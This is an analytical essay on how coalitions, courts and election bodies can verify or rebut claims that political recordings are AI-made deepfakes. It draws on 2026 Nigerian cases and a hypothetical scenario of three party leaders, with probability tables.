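On 27 August 2026, less than five months before Nigeria's presidential election, the country's Defence Headquarters said AI had produced a video of the defence chief, General Olufemi Oluyede, making partisan political statements. Naija News' *Military Speaks On Viral Video Linking CDS Oluyede To Politics* (2026) quotes the claim but no technical evidence for it. In June the headquarters had dismissed another video as bearing "clear signs of digital manipulation", according to allAfrica's *Nigeria*, which does not say what the signs were.

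iAfrica reports that the August statement listed five verified channels, on Facebook, X, Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube. Such a list helps against forged statements from the headquarters, because anyone who receives one can look for it on the official accounts. But Meta owns three of the five platforms, so a fault or a hacked login at one company could affect most of the list. The channels also prove only who issued the denial. The headquarters could have used the same five to deny a genuine video, and iAfrica notes that it announced no investigation.

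An official channel can settle more when the body that runs it also decides the fact in question. Nigeria's electoral commission fears a deepfake announcing a postponement on the eve of the vote. Only the commission can postpone the vote, so its denial would be conclusive for anyone who received it in time. Ajayi (2026), in *2027*, reports a speech on 2 November in which the commission's chairman, Joash Amupitan, said that a fake video could spread everywhere in thirty minutes and that it would be hard to undo the harm with a written rebuttal three hours later. He wanted fact-checkers to have direct contact with commission staff who could confirm facts within minutes, and he wanted agencies to agree on who alerts whom and to rehearse for an AI-driven crisis.

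In Slovakia, Denník N called the clip a hoax 38 minutes after someone sent Monika Tódová a link, although Amupitan cited the case as one where fact-checkers and the media could not respond in time. Most of the delay came before she knew the clip existed. A coalition could avoid much of that delay if its members promised to tell one another at once about any damaging recording they receive.

Some checks rely more on asking people who would know than on examining the recording. Philip (2026), in *INEC deploys AI unit to combat misinformation ahead of 2027 polls*, describes a claim in a viral video that members of Nigeria's youth service corps were being killed in Abuja on an election day. The electoral commission says it worked with the corps, which could find out whether its own members were safe, to check and debunk the claim.

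The commission had similar inside knowledge after a nationwide rehearsal of voter accreditation on 28 November. *INEC, APC disown platform publishing purported mock election results* (Eboesomi, 2026) names the unauthorised website that published supposed results. Nigerian Tribune's *2027* explains that the rehearsal's ballots carried fictitious labels and no real party or candidate. Figures showing a presidential candidate in the lead therefore could not be genuine.

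In the Nigerian Tribune's *EU to Nigeria*, EU ambassador Gautier Mignot advised the country to decide in advance who authenticates a disputed message and who announces the answer. In a coalition, different people should probably do these two jobs. Otherwise a press officer who wants a quick denial will also judge whether the denial is true.

### What a claim of fabrication should include

Allies can call a leader back to confirm whether she sent a message, but a call can't establish whether a recording of her saying something damaging to someone else is real, because her denial alone proves little.

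*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* proposes a way for the International Criminal Court to handle denials that a recording is real. The court's judges have not yet had to decide a fully developed claim that evidence is AI-made. Under the proposal, the party offering a recording would first explain where it came from and how it was stored. A recording of a commander giving an illegal order would need a fuller explanation than a clip used only for background.

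The party alleging fabrication would then have to give a reason to doubt this particular file. Saying that AI can fake videos would not be enough. A missing original, several inconsistent versions, an unexplained edit or a source known for spreading fakes would justify a closer look. The judges could order the release of the original, hear an expert, give the recording less weight or, in exceptional cases, exclude it.

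The objector would not have to prove that the recording was fake. The court's statute forbids making an accused person disprove the case, and the article compares its proposal to the existing rule that defendants must give notice of an alibi. The proposal would also require less detail from the objector when the other side holds the evidence. A coalition leader accused by an anonymous clip often lacks the evidence too, so her partners should give her the file exactly as they received it before they expect a precise answer.

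Partners can fairly ask the accused leader for more than a court could, because they are deciding whether to rely on her, not whether to imprison her. They can ask where she was, whether she knows the other speaker and which words in the recording are wrong. They have less power over the accuser, who may be anonymous and refuse to explain how the recording was made. That secrecy is a reason to give the clip less weight, although genuine whistleblowers also hide their identities.

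Investigators can often test a recording better by its context than by its sound. If a speaker mentions a vote or a storm, they can work out when the conversation must have happened and compare the date with diaries and phone records. They can also separately question the other people who were supposedly present, before those people can agree on a story. The original device may hold a longer version of the conversation, a less compressed file and other recordings made with the same microphone.

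Even the device is not conclusive, since a forger can copy a fake onto it. *Synthetic Doubt* points out that careful storage proves only that a file has not changed since somebody collected it. An authentic recording can also mislead if the speakers staged the conversation. Investigators should therefore look for evidence that the accuser did not supply, such as the phone company's call records.

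### Who should judge

In April 2026 Nigeria's electoral commission had to investigate an accusation against its chairman, Amupitan. Screenshots showed an account in his name replying "Victory is sure" to an official of the governing party, the APC, who was celebrating local results in 2023. The commission said the account was not his. In Legit.ng's *"Grok can hallucinate"*, the commission's technology director promised to bring in an outside expert and warned against relying on the chatbot Grok, which some people had asked about the account.

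The expert cleared Amupitan. According to Premium Times' *X Account Controversy*, the commission's "greatest proof" was that the reply appeared 13 minutes before the post it answered. But in The Whistler's *Amupitan*, Gbenga Sesan, who runs Paradigm Initiative, points out that the official had edited his post. The post displayed the time of its last edit, so the original could easily have come before the reply.

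Journalists found evidence that the account might be Amupitan's. The ICIR's *Digital footprints link INEC Chairman to pro-APC X account* describes an attempt to recover the account's password, in which X displayed a partly hidden phone number and email addresses that resembled his. According to the report, only X's login and device records could establish who owned the account. The commission said its tests had found no link between Amupitan and the account.

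The two sides may have examined different accounts. The Whistler reports that the commission dated the account to 10 April 2026. The ICIR quotes an identification number, obtained from Grok, that encodes a creation date of 6 September 2022. Sesan said that someone had created a new account in April under the old account's former username, so the commission's expert may have dated the new one. Neither date shows who wrote the reply.

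The investigation did not end the dispute. Innocent (2026), in *INEC chairman Amupitan denies operating pro-Tinubu X account*, reports that Amupitan was still denying on 13 November that he ran the account. On 30 November Peter Obi, an opposition candidate for president, called him a "master rigger", which the commission condemned as unsubstantiated (quoted in Premium Times' *Nigeria* (2026)). Whoever is right, Obi's supporters are unlikely to accept the commission's word about a disputed recording of Obi. Aihe (2026), in *AI as election bogey*, writes that a failure in the commission's own computer system, not AI, marred the 2023 election. A body that judges authenticity can also blame forgers for its own mistakes.

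An accused leader's party has a similar conflict of interest. It can get her diary and phone faster than anyone else, but partners will readily believe its findings only if they go against her. A joint panel with a member from each party is harder to dismiss, and its members understand the leaders' private jokes and habits. But a member whose own leader wants the nomination may be too quick to find the accused guilty.

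Journalists can persuade an anonymous source to show them an original by promising to protect the source's identity, but they may not work quickly enough. Dapo Olorunyomi, the publisher of Premium Times, warned in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) that falsehoods often spread faster than reporters can check them, and that money troubles have weakened newsrooms. Outside experts can examine a file and a phone, but they don't know the speakers. These experts are more credible if all the partners choose and pay them before any accusation appears. If the suspected forger is an AI system, the partners also need to know which AI tools the experts use.

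A sole verifier has dangerous power. It can suppress a genuine recording or demand favours from a leader who needs clearing, and an attacker can concentrate on bribing, hacking or smearing that one person or body. Using several independent verifiers reduces the danger, but waiting for them all takes time. In the table, each examiner is assumed to have an 80 percent chance of finishing within twelve hours and a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others.

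| Rule for reaching a verdict | Chance of a verdict within 12 hours | Chance that the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One examiner decides | 80% | 10% |
| Two of three examiners agree | 83% | 2% |
| All three examiners agree | 37% | 0.1% |

Most of the delay comes from requiring all three examiners to agree. Waiting for two to agree takes no longer than waiting for one, provided that the partners have appointed all three beforehand. If an attacker controls one of the three and all of them report, the majority will be wrong 19 percent of the time, whereas a sole examiner under the attacker's control can give the wrong answer every time.

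The examiners' errors are more likely to be independent if one analyses the file, another questions witnesses and the third checks phone records.

### A clip 48 hours before a decision

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo lead three parties that will choose a joint candidate at noon on Friday, and Ada is the favourite. At noon on Wednesday, an anonymous account sends Ben an audio clip of a phone call. In it, a voice like Ada's tells a donor that she will give someone else the interior ministry she has promised Ben. The voice mentions "this afternoon's vote", which would date the call to the evening of 3 March.

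The leaders agreed on a procedure when they formed the alliance, before any of them knew who would need it. Ben sends the untouched file to Ada and Cleo within an hour and calls them on the numbers they exchanged in person. All three sign a promise not to comment on the clip or leave the talks before ten on Friday morning. Each can now see that the other two are waiting, so nobody has to leave early for fear of being left behind.

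They also call in three people they chose in advance. A sound expert examines the clip, a retired judge questions witnesses and checks phone records, and a journalist tries to reach the source.

Ada has to give these investigators a signed answer by six on Wednesday evening, before she learns what they have found. In it, she says whether the call took place, where she was on 3 March and whether anyone has changed her words. She also lets the expert copy her phone's records for that day and asks her phone company to release its own list of calls. This gives her a chance to offer facts that others can confirm if she is innocent, and prevents her from adjusting her story later to fit the evidence if she is guilty.

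If the clip is fake, Ada answers that she has never spoken to the donor and spent that evening negotiating with Ben's and Cleo's deputies. On Thursday the judge questions the deputies separately, and both say that Ada stayed in the room from seven to midnight. The source stops replying when the journalist asks for the original. The sound expert can't reach a conclusion, but the judge and the journalist agree that the clip is almost certainly fake. The leaders go ahead with the vote, and if the clip has become public, they reject the clip together.

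If the clip is genuine, Ada may deny it just as firmly and say she was at home alone. But the phone company's records show an eleven-minute call to the donor that evening, and the donor's assistant, who recorded it, shows the journalist the full recording on a phone. The investigators listen to the whole call in case Ada was joking or repeating a rumour, and find that she meant it. By Friday morning Ben and Cleo know that she planned to break her promise and signed a false answer about it. They can choose another candidate, or keep Ada on terms that no longer depend on her word.

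In the opening section, Cleo, who trusts Ada, thought such a betrayal 10 percent likely before she heard the clip, while Ben thought it 50 percent likely. Suppose an innocent Ada could produce an alibi this good 60 percent of the time, and a guilty Ada 5 percent of the time. Suppose also that a matching call would appear on the phone company's list 70 percent of the time if the clip was genuine, and 5 percent of the time if it was fake, because a forger might have seen Ada's phone records and chosen the time of a real call.

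| Evidence so far | Cleo's belief that Ada is guilty | Ben's belief that Ada is guilty | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clip alone | 31% | 80% | 49 points |
| The clip and a confirmed alibi | 4% | 25% | 21 points |
| The clip and a matching call | 86% | 98% | 12 points |

Either discovery brings the two allies closer together. After the alibi, Ben's doubt about Ada is still 25 percent, but he trusts her more than he did before the clip arrived.

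Real investigations will often find neither. Ada might have been at home alone, the donor might use an app that leaves no record with the phone company, and the source might disappear. If the leaders always postponed the vote in such cases, anyone with a voice cloner could delay it. If they always went ahead, a guilty leader would gain by stalling. They could instead count it against Ada if she refused to share evidence she had, but not if she had none.

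They could also make the decision depend less on Ada's honesty. Ada could promise Ben his ministry in a signed public agreement, and Cleo could promise to leave the government if Ada broke it. That would address a clip about a broken promise, but not one in which Ada planned to rig the count.

An attacker who knew the procedure might send the clip at eleven on Friday morning, an hour before the vote. That would give the leaders time to call one another and promise to wait, but probably not to question the deputies or get the phone company's list. They should decide in advance whether a late clip can postpone the vote, and for how long. A single two-day extension would give the investigators time to work, and refusing a second one would stop the attacker from delaying the vote repeatedly with new clips.
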